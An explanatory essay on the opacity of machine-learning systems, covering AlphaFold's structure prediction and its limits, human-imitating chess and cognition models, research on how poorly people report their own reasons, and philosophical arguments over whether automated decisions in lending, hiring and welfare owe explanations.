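A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. By 2021 experimenters had worked out the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, often after months or years of work on a single one, while biologists knew the amino acid sequences of billions. Researchers had tried for decades to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence.

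The laws of physics should in principle be enough to predict a protein's structure, but *Starting at Go* recounts that purely physical calculations fell short, and by around 2010 researchers had turned to evolution for clues. Suppose that a large amino acid at position 20 of a protein presses against a small one at position 85. If a mutation makes the one at position 85 larger, the protein may work only if the one at position 20 becomes smaller. Over many species the two positions will vary together, even though they are far apart in the chain. A computer can find such a pattern, which is evidence that the two touch.

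Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to the positions of its atoms:

1. Software searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table with one row per protein and one column per position. It also collects the known structures of a few related proteins, if there are any.
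2. The network sets up a second table with an entry for each pair of positions, which holds information about how the two amino acids lie relative to each other.
3. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, revises both tables in turn. Patterns of shared variation in the first table update the pairs, and the pairs influence how the network reads the first table. Other updates use geometry. If A is 5 units from B and B is 6 units from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart, so the network uses two sides of each triangle to revise the third.
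4. A structure module treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module shifts and turns them into place. Small networks then calculate the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another.
5. The network feeds the result back in as input and repeats the process, for four passes in all.
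6. A conventional physics program makes small adjustments that remove impossible bonds and clashes. These adjustments do not improve accuracy on the usual measures.

The team trained the network on experimental structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by April 2018. They also trained it on AlphaFold's most confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences.

### Blind tests and the confidence score

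Biologists can check AlphaFold far more strictly than a lender can check its credit model. Every two years, an assessment called CASP gives research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved, or are about to solve, but have not released, so nobody can have trained a model on the answers. The groups usually have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The organisers also choose proteins that are harder to predict, on average, than a random new entry in the archive.

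In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5. The backbone figure leaves out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein, which reduces the effect of flaws in the experimental structures but may exclude some real prediction errors. Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold on 3,144 newer structures without close relatives in its training data and found a median backbone error of 1.46 ångströms.

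AlphaFold 2 has known weaknesses that its average accuracy does not show. Its accuracy drops substantially when the software finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also does much worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein chain.

Biologists who use a new prediction usually have no experimental structure to compare it with, so they rely on a confidence score called pLDDT. The underlying measure, lDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and records how well a prediction reproduces the distances between atoms that lie near each other. AlphaFold estimates what this measure would be for each amino acid if somebody determined the real structure. Over 10,795 protein chains the fitted relation was

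actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so chains with a pLDDT of 90 scored about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which is good but leaves room for individual chains well above or below the line.

A high pLDDT is a reason to trust the local shape. Two regions can each have the right shape and still be in the wrong position relative to each other, so AlphaFold produces a separate confidence estimate for the overall arrangement. The score doesn't explain the shape in terms of forces between atoms. It is another output of the same network, and it is reliable on the kinds of protein the researchers checked it on.

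The review *AlphaFold3* describes a test on artificial proteins made of perfectly repeated sequences. AlphaFold 2 often predicted, with high confidence, that these proteins would fold into a long, regular coil, which is biologically implausible. AlphaFold 3 made this mistake less often and gave the improbable coils lower confidence scores.

The review also covers 92 proteins that switch between two shapes. In more than 280,000 predictions, the model found only seven of the switched shapes. The researchers often attributed its successes to memorised structures from the training data. A biologist with a single confident prediction for such a protein might never learn that it has a second shape.

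### Physics or patterns

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including potential drugs. A predictor could get this binding right because it has learned the physics of attraction and repulsion, or because the protein resembles one in the archive. Blind tests on natural proteins cannot easily distinguish these explanations, since natural proteins tend to have relatives.

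*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) therefore used proteins that nature would not have produced. The researchers tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models: RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. One test protein was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Positively charged side chains in CDK2 hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups in place. The researchers replaced the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain. They did the same with MEK1, a protein whose structure was not in any of the models' training data.

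Without the side chains, most of what attached ATP to CDK2 is gone, but the models largely kept ATP in its old position. They had to put it somewhere, because these programs return a combined structure for whatever molecules a user enters. But a model that had learned what holds ATP in place would have no particular reason to put it in the old position.

A 2026 study, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, applied a similar idea to the shape of the protein itself. The predicted structures stayed the same after sequence changes that should physically have altered them. The study also found failures in the confidence scores, which is more worrying because those scores are meant to show users when a prediction is unreliable.

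These results don't undo AlphaFold's record on natural proteins, which evolution has selected for stable shapes. They matter most to people who design new proteins and need to know whether a sequence nobody has made will fold as predicted. *AlphaInterp*, a 2026 study of AlphaFold 3's internal workings, gives this as a reason for studying them. Researchers have built many other tools on AlphaFold, and those tools may have the same limits if its predictions come mainly from patterns in the training data.

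### Explaining the model and explaining the protein

Even a complete account of AlphaFold would not explain how proteins fold. Jumper and colleagues trained an extra structure module for each of the network's 48 blocks to see what structure it would have produced at each stage. Over four passes, this produced 192 intermediate structures. For one bacterial transport protein, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged large parts through many layers before reaching a final structure.

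A film of these stages shows the network's estimate improving, although it looks like a protein folding. The pieces all start on top of one another, and the chain frequently breaks during the calculation, which helps the network adjust one region without moving the rest. A real protein stays in one piece and folds through a sequence of physical states. Jumper and colleagues present their work as a solution to predicting the final structure, which is only one component of the protein folding problem.

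In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) asks why philosophers are so pessimistic about opaque networks while scientists keep making discoveries with them. He argues that how much opacity matters depends on how scientists use a network's output. If they treat it as a scientific claim or base a high-stakes decision on it, they need a justification, which opacity may prevent them from having. If they treat it as a suggestion about what to investigate, the experiment that follows provides the justification, and the source of the idea doesn't matter much. Philosophers of science call this second use the context of discovery.

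Drug researchers can make good use of AlphaFold 2's predicted structures without knowing why the network proposed them, because laboratory tests can show which of the resulting molecules bind. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* summarises earlier tests in which the predicted structures were worse than experimental ones at showing how known molecules bind. Yet when chemists searched for new binding molecules, they found about as many, of about the same quality, with either kind of structure.

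Duede's condition is hard to meet. Chemists, like doctors who biopsy only the moles that a program flags, rarely discover what a model wrongly passed over. Once other researchers use a predicted structure as input to their own software, it also tends to function as a claim rather than a suggestion, even if nobody has decided to accept it as one.

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022), a particle physicist at Harvard, doubts that people should expect to understand what machines discover. His example is the top quark, a short-lived particle that physicists can identify from the debris of its decay. The traditional method looks for features that theory predicts, but a neural network trained on simulated data, without any theory, performs significantly better. Researchers have tried to extract simple measurements from such networks, but the full network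 always does better, and Schwartz thinks this extra performance is the reason to use it. He expects the gap to grow as networks get larger, and asks why machines should be able to explain things to people when people can't teach calculus to a cat.

Schwartz is replying to Mario Krenn and colleagues, who hold that a machine that really understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. He answers that this test measures the person being taught as much as the machine.

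Schwartz's case is persuasive for sorting particles, because physicists can test the network on simulated events with known answers, and they would lose accuracy if they insisted on a rule simple enough to remember. His argument about cats is weaker, because it rests on comparing the number of parameters in a network with the number of connections in a brain, and size alone doesn't determine whether a particular result can be explained. AlphaZero was already far stronger than any grandmaster, and the grandmasters seem to have picked up some of its ideas from about a dozen examples. They didn't learn everything it could do, which fits Schwartz's view, but what they learned was useful to them.

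An opaque prediction is only a starting point for a biologist who wants to know why a protein folds as it does. She wants to know which forces hold a binding site together and what would happen if she altered it, which is the kind of question used in the glycine tests. If a future model could answer every such question correctly, she could look up the effect of any change, as a sailor can look up the times of the tides without knowing that the moon affects them. She could also try thousands of changes on a computer and search for a regularity in the results. But she won't understand why the protein folds as it does until a person or an AI system states that regularity in terms she can follow.

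## What it means for a machine to think like a human

People who want a machine to state its conclusions in terms they can follow may not care whether it resembles them. Others do care, and would trust a lender's system more if it thought like a loan officer. But "thinks like a human" can mean at least four things, and a system can resemble people in one of these ways but not in another.

A machine can give the same answers as a person without making the same errors. A calculator and a student both find that 52 − 38 is 14. When the student makes a mistake, she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and writes 26, which no working calculator does.

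A machine can also make the same errors without having the same concepts. A program that stored the girl's old worksheets would answer 26 wherever she did, but nothing in it would correspond to a column of digits or to borrowing a ten.

Even agents with the same concepts can act for different reasons. Suppose two loan officers know what unstable employment is, and both refuse an applicant who has had five jobs in two years. One refuses her because of the five jobs and the other because he dislikes her accent. These are their motivating reasons, the considerations that moved them to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moved anyone. The accent moved the second officer, but it is not a normative reason for refusing her. A system could therefore share a person's answers, errors, concepts and motivating reasons and still be unable to justify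 its conclusion, because the person couldn't justify it either.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie wanted people to be able to follow a machine's reasoning, whether or not the machine reasoned as they do. His favourite example was the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work out the best move in every possible position and store the results in a table of about 4 million entries. The side with the queen can win from nearly all positions, and chess masters ordinarily can win them against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, the masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day repeatedly failed to win against the table's defence.

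According to Michie, whom van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the masters then wanted to know the ideas behind the defence. Neither Thompson nor his program could tell them. The table paired positions with moves and contained no goals or themes, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

A person can easily use a table that lists a move for each chess position, but can't see the point of the move. A program at the opposite extreme contains only the rules of chess and searches every continuation to the end. A person can understand that method completely but can't carry it out, because it takes far too much calculation. Programs between these extremes divide the ending into stages, recognise each stage by a few simple features, and calculate a short way towards its goal. Michie's "human window" is the range of methods that a person can both understand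 and carry out, because they require neither too much memory nor too much calculation.

Michie thought the window mattered wherever people have to supervise a machine. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in control of a rolling mill and kept human operators to override it if it seemed about to fail. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not understand what the mill was doing under computer control. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was running well, and once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they should have.

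A program can state its knowledge in human terms and still fall outside the window, as an example in Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) shows. Ross Quinlan had an algorithm learn when the side with a rook can capture a knight or give checkmate by its second move. He supplied 715 example positions, described by 49 features that people had chosen. In 34 seconds the algorithm produced a decision tree, a branching series of tests on those features. The tree ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write by hand, but a chess master who looked at it could not understand any part of it.

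The same article also describes a program that learned rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases and misclassified one of 376 new plants. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had stated his own rules, which were 83 per cent accurate, and after much work he raised their accuracy to 93 per cent. He then adopted the program's rules as his reference material.

Michie's three criteria for machine learning, from 1988, separate these cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises them:

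- A weak learner gets better at prediction as it learns from data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- An ultra-strong learner also communicates it to people in a form that improves their performance beyond what they could achieve by studying the data alone.

A lender's neural network meets only the weak criterion. Quinlan's tree meets the strong criterion, but the master's reaction suggests that it would fail the ultra-strong one. The soybean rules seem more likely to pass, although Jacobsen's decision to adopt them doesn't show that his own diagnoses improved.

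*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Cognitive science students studied examples from an invented branch of chemistry. The researchers asked 22 of them to state the rule behind the examples, but only 13 tried and only one got it right. The other 21 then read a learning program's statement of the rule and roughly tripled their average score on questions about the invented chemistry. This is a modest kind of teaching, since the students only had to apply a short rule in front of them, but it does test whether people can use the rule.

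Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) taught people simple two-player games using rules that a machine had learned. Compared with people who learned by themselves, those taught did significantly better when the rules fell within a "cognitive window", a limit based on human mental capacity, and significantly worse when the rules fell outside it. The likely reason, according to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), is that learning a rule outside the window requires people to consider more possibilities than their working memory can manage.

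Fluent explanations do not necessarily teach people either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which learners choose which examples to ask about. The grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's ideas, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether AlphaZero met Michie's criterion.

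### Maia and human chess mistakes

Chess researchers have also tried to build programs that play as people do. Maia, from a group that includes Ashton Anderson at the University of Toronto, predicts the move a person would make, which is often not the best one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes the original version, a set of networks each trained on the games of players near one rating. Chess ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. The researchers left out the search that makes chess engines strong because it made Maia worse at predicting people's moves.

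According to the project's website, Maia Chess, the researchers tested every network on nine sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. The worst result came from the network trained on 1900-rated players when it predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. It was right 46 per cent of the time, which equalled the best result of the strong engines Stockfish and Leela at any level. Even a program that does not try to imitate people will often choose the same move as they do, because people often play good moves.

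*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present the latest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. Maia-3 predicted 57.1 per cent of the moves in 884,049 positions from fast online games, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on a chess program that uses Maia-3 to guide its search, breaks down prediction accuracy by rating. Its test positions come from somewhat slower games than those Maia-3 learned from.

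| Player's rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 58.0% |

Up to a rating of 2800, stronger players are easier to predict. *Maia-2* suggests this is because good moves are more certain, while bad ones can be close to random. No program could predict every move, since two players of the same strength often choose different moves in the same position.

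Some of the improvement comes from information that matters to people but hardly to an engine. Monroe and colleagues found that their networks predicted better when given the previous seven positions as well as the current one, presumably because people follow plans. A newer model also uses the players' clocks. According to *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), it beats Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 when the player is very short of time, a situation that Maia-3's training left out.

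Maia's success at predicting mistakes does not show that it makes them for human reasons. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They wanted to know whether the low setting removes the relevant chess knowledge from the network's calculations or leaves it there unused.

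They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether a given concept, such as a threat to a particular piece, applies to the position. Across 172 concepts the probes were about 96 per cent accurate, with almost no difference between rating settings. Yet at the settings where Maia-2 went wrong, about 94 per cent of its moves failed to deal with the relevant concept, for instance by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece.

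The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80.0 per cent when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest setting. The information needed for a good move was therefore present even when Maia-2 was playing like a beginner.

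The result is limited because each retrained layer specialised in one concept and usually did worse than the original layer on positions that depended on other concepts. The 172 concepts also describe only the current board, not plans several moves deep. And Jiao and colleagues did not test human beginners, some of whom also know what a threat is and overlook it. The study does establish that a beginner's mistakes are not good evidence of what the beginner knows, which matters to anyone who uses a simulated pupil to find out what real pupils understand.

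### Centaur and the argument from behaviour

Centaur extends this kind of imitation from chess to psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other tasks, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. Centaur then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and did so better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the task changed, such as when a new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets.

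Critics replied that matching human behaviour does not show that a model uses human processes. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory, according to a report in *Science*. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could recall as many as 256. It could also produce reaction times of one millisecond, too fast for any human nervous system.

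When Liu and Ding, of Zhejiang University, changed Centaur's instructions to tell it to choose one particular option every time, it often kept predicting what the original participants had chosen. A person who understood the new instructions would have followed them. Centaur's behavior suggests that it relied partly on statistical patterns in the transcripts rather than on an understanding of the task.

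Behaviour is still useful evidence despite these objections. Psychologists have to infer what happens in people's minds largely from what people do. If a model matched people on many unfamiliar tasks, including their limits and timing, that would be hard to explain without some similarity of process. Newell and Simon applied a test of this kind to their General Problem Solver. Centaur predicts people's ordinary choices impressively well, but its memory span shows that it works under very different constraints.

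### How well people report their own reasons

People are not very good at explaining themselves, so a future system that passed all these tests and reasoned as people do presumably wouldn't be either. Michie ran into this problem with the experts whose knowledge he wanted to put into computers. They were confident they could state their rules, but his laboratory found that the more complex a skill was, the less of it they could put into words. The experts taught apprentices mainly by example.

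*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, presents evidence that people confidently give reasons that did not influence them. In one study, they asked 52 people in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

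In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

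A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows from the same year comes closer to a real decision. Students read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor and judged her on several qualities. The researchers varied facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, to measure each fact's effect. They also asked the students how much each fact had influenced them, and asked people who had not seen the file to guess. The students' reports agreed closely with these guesses, but matched the measured effects only for judgements of her intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a judgement, they often infer a plausible cause from ideas shared across their culture rather than observe the actual one.

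In choice-blindness experiments, people defend choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of the statements people had rated in a questionnaire on moral issues. Of 160 participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

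This evidence does not show that people never know their reasons. Most of these choices were unimportant, and in the stocking study there was no good reason to find. People can also do better with help. In a version of the face experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), an interviewer guided some participants through how they had made their choice before asking for their reasons. Those participants detected 80 per cent of the switches, compared with 33 per cent without the interview. But loan officers rarely get such an interview before explaining a refusal. The study of the job applicant also suggests that sincere people can be wrong about what swayed them, even in decisions that applicants want explained.

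Thinking like a human therefore does not guarantee that a machine can justify its conclusions, nor is it necessary for doing so. MYCIN could cite the exact rules behind its advice, though it was not presented as thinking like a physician, and a computer-checked proof is valid no matter how strange the process that found it.

### A double standard for machines?

It may seem unfair to demand more transparency from machines than from people if human decisions are opaque too. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues make this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). A loan officer explains a refusal by mentioning the applicant's debts and the bank's aims. Nobody asks for a record of her brain activity, which would be useless to the applicant. Zerilli and colleagues argue that many demands for transparent AI are for the machine's equivalent of that record.

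Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of explaining behaviour. One can explain what a chess computer does by its circuits, by the design of its program, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims, as in "it moved the rook because it wanted to protect the pawn". Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance, and people use it for one another all the time. Zerilli and colleagues think such explanations should normally be enough for machines too. They would still expect machines to give reasons, but would hold them to the standard people already have to meet.

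In *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that some situations, particularly in automated transport, justify a stricter standard for algorithms. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, and the explanation is that it "believed" the road was clear. When a human driver says this, other people can picture what happened, because they have similar eyes and know how glare or a moment's distraction can hide a bicycle. But the car may have missed the cyclist because of a pattern on his jacket that wouldn't fool a human. To prevent another accident and find out how many other cars have the same fault, engineers need an explanation of the car's design.

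This reply is persuasive for faults that engineers can look for and repair, but weaker when an applicant only wants to know which facts counted against her. She might learn less from an account of the design than from a short, true statement of reasons.

Uwe Peters questions the comparison between human and machine explanations in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2023). He accepts that people's reports of their reasons are often inaccurate, but argues that giving a reason also changes what people do next. A loan officer who tells an applicant that her debts were above 40 per cent of her income has made a kind of commitment. If the officer lends the next day to someone with the same income and higher debts, colleagues can accuse her of inconsistency. Most people try to avoid that by acting as they said they would, so giving an explanation helps make it true. When a separate program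 explains a neural network's output, the explanation doesn't change the network's next decision.

Research on choice blindness offers Peters some unexpected support. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) led people to believe they had answered political questions differently than they had. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers, and moved further among those who had also explained those answers. A reason made up on the spot can apparently guide what someone thinks later. That doesn't help the applicant the officer has already refused, since the stated reason may still not be the actual reason for the refusal. Someone who commits to a bad reason may also then apply it more consistently.

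Peters's argument also applies more to opaque models with separate explanations than to machines in general. A lender that uses a simple formula with published weights will apply the same weights to tomorrow's applicant, more reliably than any officer trying to be consistent. Language models are harder to classify, because the reasons they write become part of the text from which they produce their next words, but that alone doesn't make those reasons faithful. As for the double standard, an officer's sincere explanation is weak evidence of why she refused the last applicant, but the next applicant can hold her to it. A lender that replaces her with an opaque model has to provide that assurance in some other way.

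## Replacing human judgement, and why reasons may be owed

Many machines take over people's work without anyone asking for that kind of assurance. Software that sorts letters by postcode does a job that clerks used to do, and its owners only have to show that the letters arrive. A lender's model differs from it in three ways, which together mark out a system that replaces judgement:

- People dispute what would count as a good decision.
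- Whoever uses the system never sees what would have happened under the option it rejected.
- The decision exercises authority over someone, who has to live with it whether or not she accepts the reasons.

The argument from performance is weaker when people disagree about the standard or can't see the outcomes, because nobody can then compile a convincing track record. When a system has authority over a particular person, that person may also have a claim to reasons.

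Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, draws a similar boundary in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He thinks careful testing should be enough for medical models, but wants the law to require a causal explanation when an automated system denies someone a job interview, bail, a loan or housing. One of his examples is a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within 24 hours. By then doctors can do little except call the family, and for that they only need to know that the model was right in nine of its last ten such predictions. None of the three marks applies here, because everyone agrees on what counts as a death, the hospital finds out the next day whether the patient died, and the call takes nothing away from the patient.

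### Hiring, lending and welfare

Employers disagree about what makes a good employee. An employer that hires 5 of 100 applicants learns how those five perform, but not how the other 95 would have performed. An employer has less authority over an applicant than a court would, since it cannot give her orders and she can apply elsewhere. But applying elsewhere may not help her if many employers buy the same software and it marks her down each time. In May 2026 Stanford HAI announced the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use, and warned in its headline of racial bias and "systemic rejection".

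Lending has a more widely accepted measure, repayment, though it doesn't show whether the lender followed the law or treated applicants fairly. A lender could also find out whether some of the people its model rejects would have repaid. Suppose the model rejects 2,000 people a month, and the lender lends to 100 of them anyway, chosen at random, and 80 repay. The lender then knows that the model rejects roughly four good borrowers for every bad one. It has made 20 bad loans to find this out, and the other 1,900 people still learn nothing about their own cases. A lender's authority, like an employer's, comes from controlling something that people need.

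Authority is clearest in welfare, where the claimant usually has no other office to go to and a refusal can leave her unable to pay the rent. Some welfare decisions are only calculations. If the law gives 300 a month to every household with an income below 1,500, anyone with the payslips can check the result. But deciding how many hours of help a disabled person needs is a judgement, because people disagree about what is enough and officials never see how she would have managed with more hours.

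*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) mentions an American case of each kind. Catherine Taylor lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her file, which was a mistake about facts. An algorithm halved Tammy Dobbs's medical assistance because it ignored one of her health conditions, and it took a lawsuit to uncover the error.

### Fraud flags and a company's own money

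A system can in effect make a decision even when an official still signs it. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives credit card fraud as an example where nobody needs an explanation. The bank locks a card when its software flags a purchase, and unlocks it when the customer confirms that she made the purchase. A false alarm annoys her, but she knows whether the purchase was hers and can overrule the software, so only the software's performance matters.

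Now suppose a welfare office uses similar software, and its officials stop payments whenever it flags a claimant. Of 10,000 claimants, 100 are cheating. The software flags 90 of them, but also 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest claimants, which is 495 people. About 85 per cent of the people who lose their payments are therefore honest. To get her payments back, an honest claimant has to prove that she did not hide any income, without knowing what made the software flag her, and she goes without money in the meantime. The software has replaced the officials' judgement, even if the office calls its flags advice.

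A high rate of agreement would not prove this by itself, since officials would also agree with flags that were nearly always right. A better test is to attach false flags to some files that the office knows to be honest and see whether officials catch them. Robbins acknowledges a similar danger with a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The program was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators. But operators may come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one, so it could do harm even when it gives no alert.

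A company that lets software choose its investments has replaced an analyst's judgement in the everyday sense. But if it invests its own money, it exercises authority over nobody, and its owners can largely agree on profit as the measure. It may never learn what a factory it didn't build would have earned, but only the company bears that loss. So unobserved outcomes alone don't create a duty to give reasons. A fund that invests other people's savings does owe them an account of its decisions, because it agreed to act for them. It would owe them the same account if a person had picked the shares.

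Setting a price can be a decision about a particular person. An insurer makes such a decision when it calculates a separate price for each customer, and a high enough price amounts to a refusal. A cinema that lets software set one ticket price for everybody makes no decision about any particular person.

### What a person could do with reasons

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people such as the flagged claimant have a right to know the reasons for decisions about them. She bases this right on an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. Her premises are that this interest is important enough to support a right and that people can't pursue it without knowing the rules behind decisions. A claimant who knows the rules can plan ahead, for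 instance by keeping the right records, and can later challenge a decision that broke them. She needs to know which rules produced the decision and what is supposed to justify them.

Robbins doubts that the person affected can do much with such information. An applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her still does not know whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. Only someone who understands lending could judge that, so he would give the explanation to the person using the system. This is a good reason to give the applicant an adviser, but not to withhold the explanation from her. Robbins accepts that she may sometimes need it to contest a mistake.

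A more serious difficulty for Vredenburgh is that self-advocacy often requires less than an explanation of the model. Taylor needed to see the false information in her file and find somebody who could correct it. A description of how the software weighed its inputs would not have helped her much. According to Cox, the error disappeared only when one conscientious person looked into it.

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), Bram Vaassen argues that opaque algorithms can undermine people's autonomy when they are used to decide about jobs or bail. He holds that autonomy includes being able to shape one's life effectively according to one's own goals and preferences. People can do this only if they know something about the causes of the events that change their lives, and opaque algorithms hide those causes. A woman whom ten employers have turned down needs to know whether to retrain,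 move house or rewrite her CV, and being told that the software is accurate doesn't help her choose.

But much of life is opaque in this way without anyone doing wrong. A café owner may never find out why people prefer the place across the road, and those people don't owe her an explanation. Vaassen's argument is more convincing when an institution with authority makes the decision, but even then an explanation may give the person affected little control. A job applicant may be rejected because of something she can't change, such as her age, or the employer may retrain the model before she applies again.

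If the concern is autonomy, a counterfactual explanation could be enough. An applicant who learns that one more year of experience would have got her an interview can act on that, even if she knows nothing else about the model. Robbins thinks machine learning will rarely provide such a simple explanation, because many inputs might have to change together to alter the result.

### What institutions owe to the public

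An applicant who got the job has no complaint, but other people may still want to know how the employer chose. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that automated systems create new power over people and intensify existing power. Such power is generally permissible only if those who hold it have the proper authority and follow legitimate procedures. Members of the political community must also be able to determine that both conditions hold, which they can't do unless the powerful can explain their decisions, including the part that computers play in them. The powerful therefore owe the community explanations, whether or not any individual asks for one.

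A critic could accept all of this but still deny that the community needs an explanation of every decision. Citizens might learn enough from the general rules, the test results and the record of appeals. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, makes a proposal along these lines. Anthropic trains its language models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Abiri wants citizens to help write such a document for each jurisdiction and developers to use it in training all the most advanced models. He expects this to open the principles to public debate but concedes that written principles do little to reveal the reasoning behind a particular decision.

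That gap matters because a system may not follow its published principles. Auditors would need to examine at least a sample of individual decisions to find out, but they could do this without explaining every decision to the applicant. Lazar's argument therefore supports a weaker duty to individuals than Vredenburgh's does. Public approval would not be enough either. Abiri describes legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power are using their power rightfully, and people can believe this about a system that treats a minority badly.

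Jocelyn Maclure's *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021) relies on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. Citizens hold different religious and moral views, so those who exercise political power over them should offer reasons that all citizens could reasonably accept. Maclure applies this to decisions that affect people's well-being, rights and opportunities. An organisation that automates such decisions should have to show that it can explain and justify them. Human minds are opaque too, but Maclure argues that this is not a double standard because people do not reason alone. Their institutions, such as courts with appeals, partly make up for the limits of individual minds.

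Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this argument fails on both of two possible readings. The first is that people must base important decisions on knowledge of how the system works. Da Silva raises the usual objections that nobody has said precisely what kind of understanding this requires, that opaque systems are often more accurate, and that the tools meant to explain them may not improve understanding. Doctors' own decisions are often opaque too. The second reading is only that citizens should hear why the state permits the system. A regulator can tell them that about an opaque system by pointing to rigorous tests of its safety and accuracy, so public reason would not require explainable AI.

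Da Silva defends opaque tools in medicine, at least for lower-risk uses, and his reply is harder to apply to hiring. A regulator can test a program that recommends treatments for depression by tracking whether patients recover. To approve a hiring program on its results, the regulator would first have to say what makes a good employee, and would then have no results for the people the program rejected. To justify permitting the program, the regulator would also have to defend the criteria, so somebody would need to know what they are.

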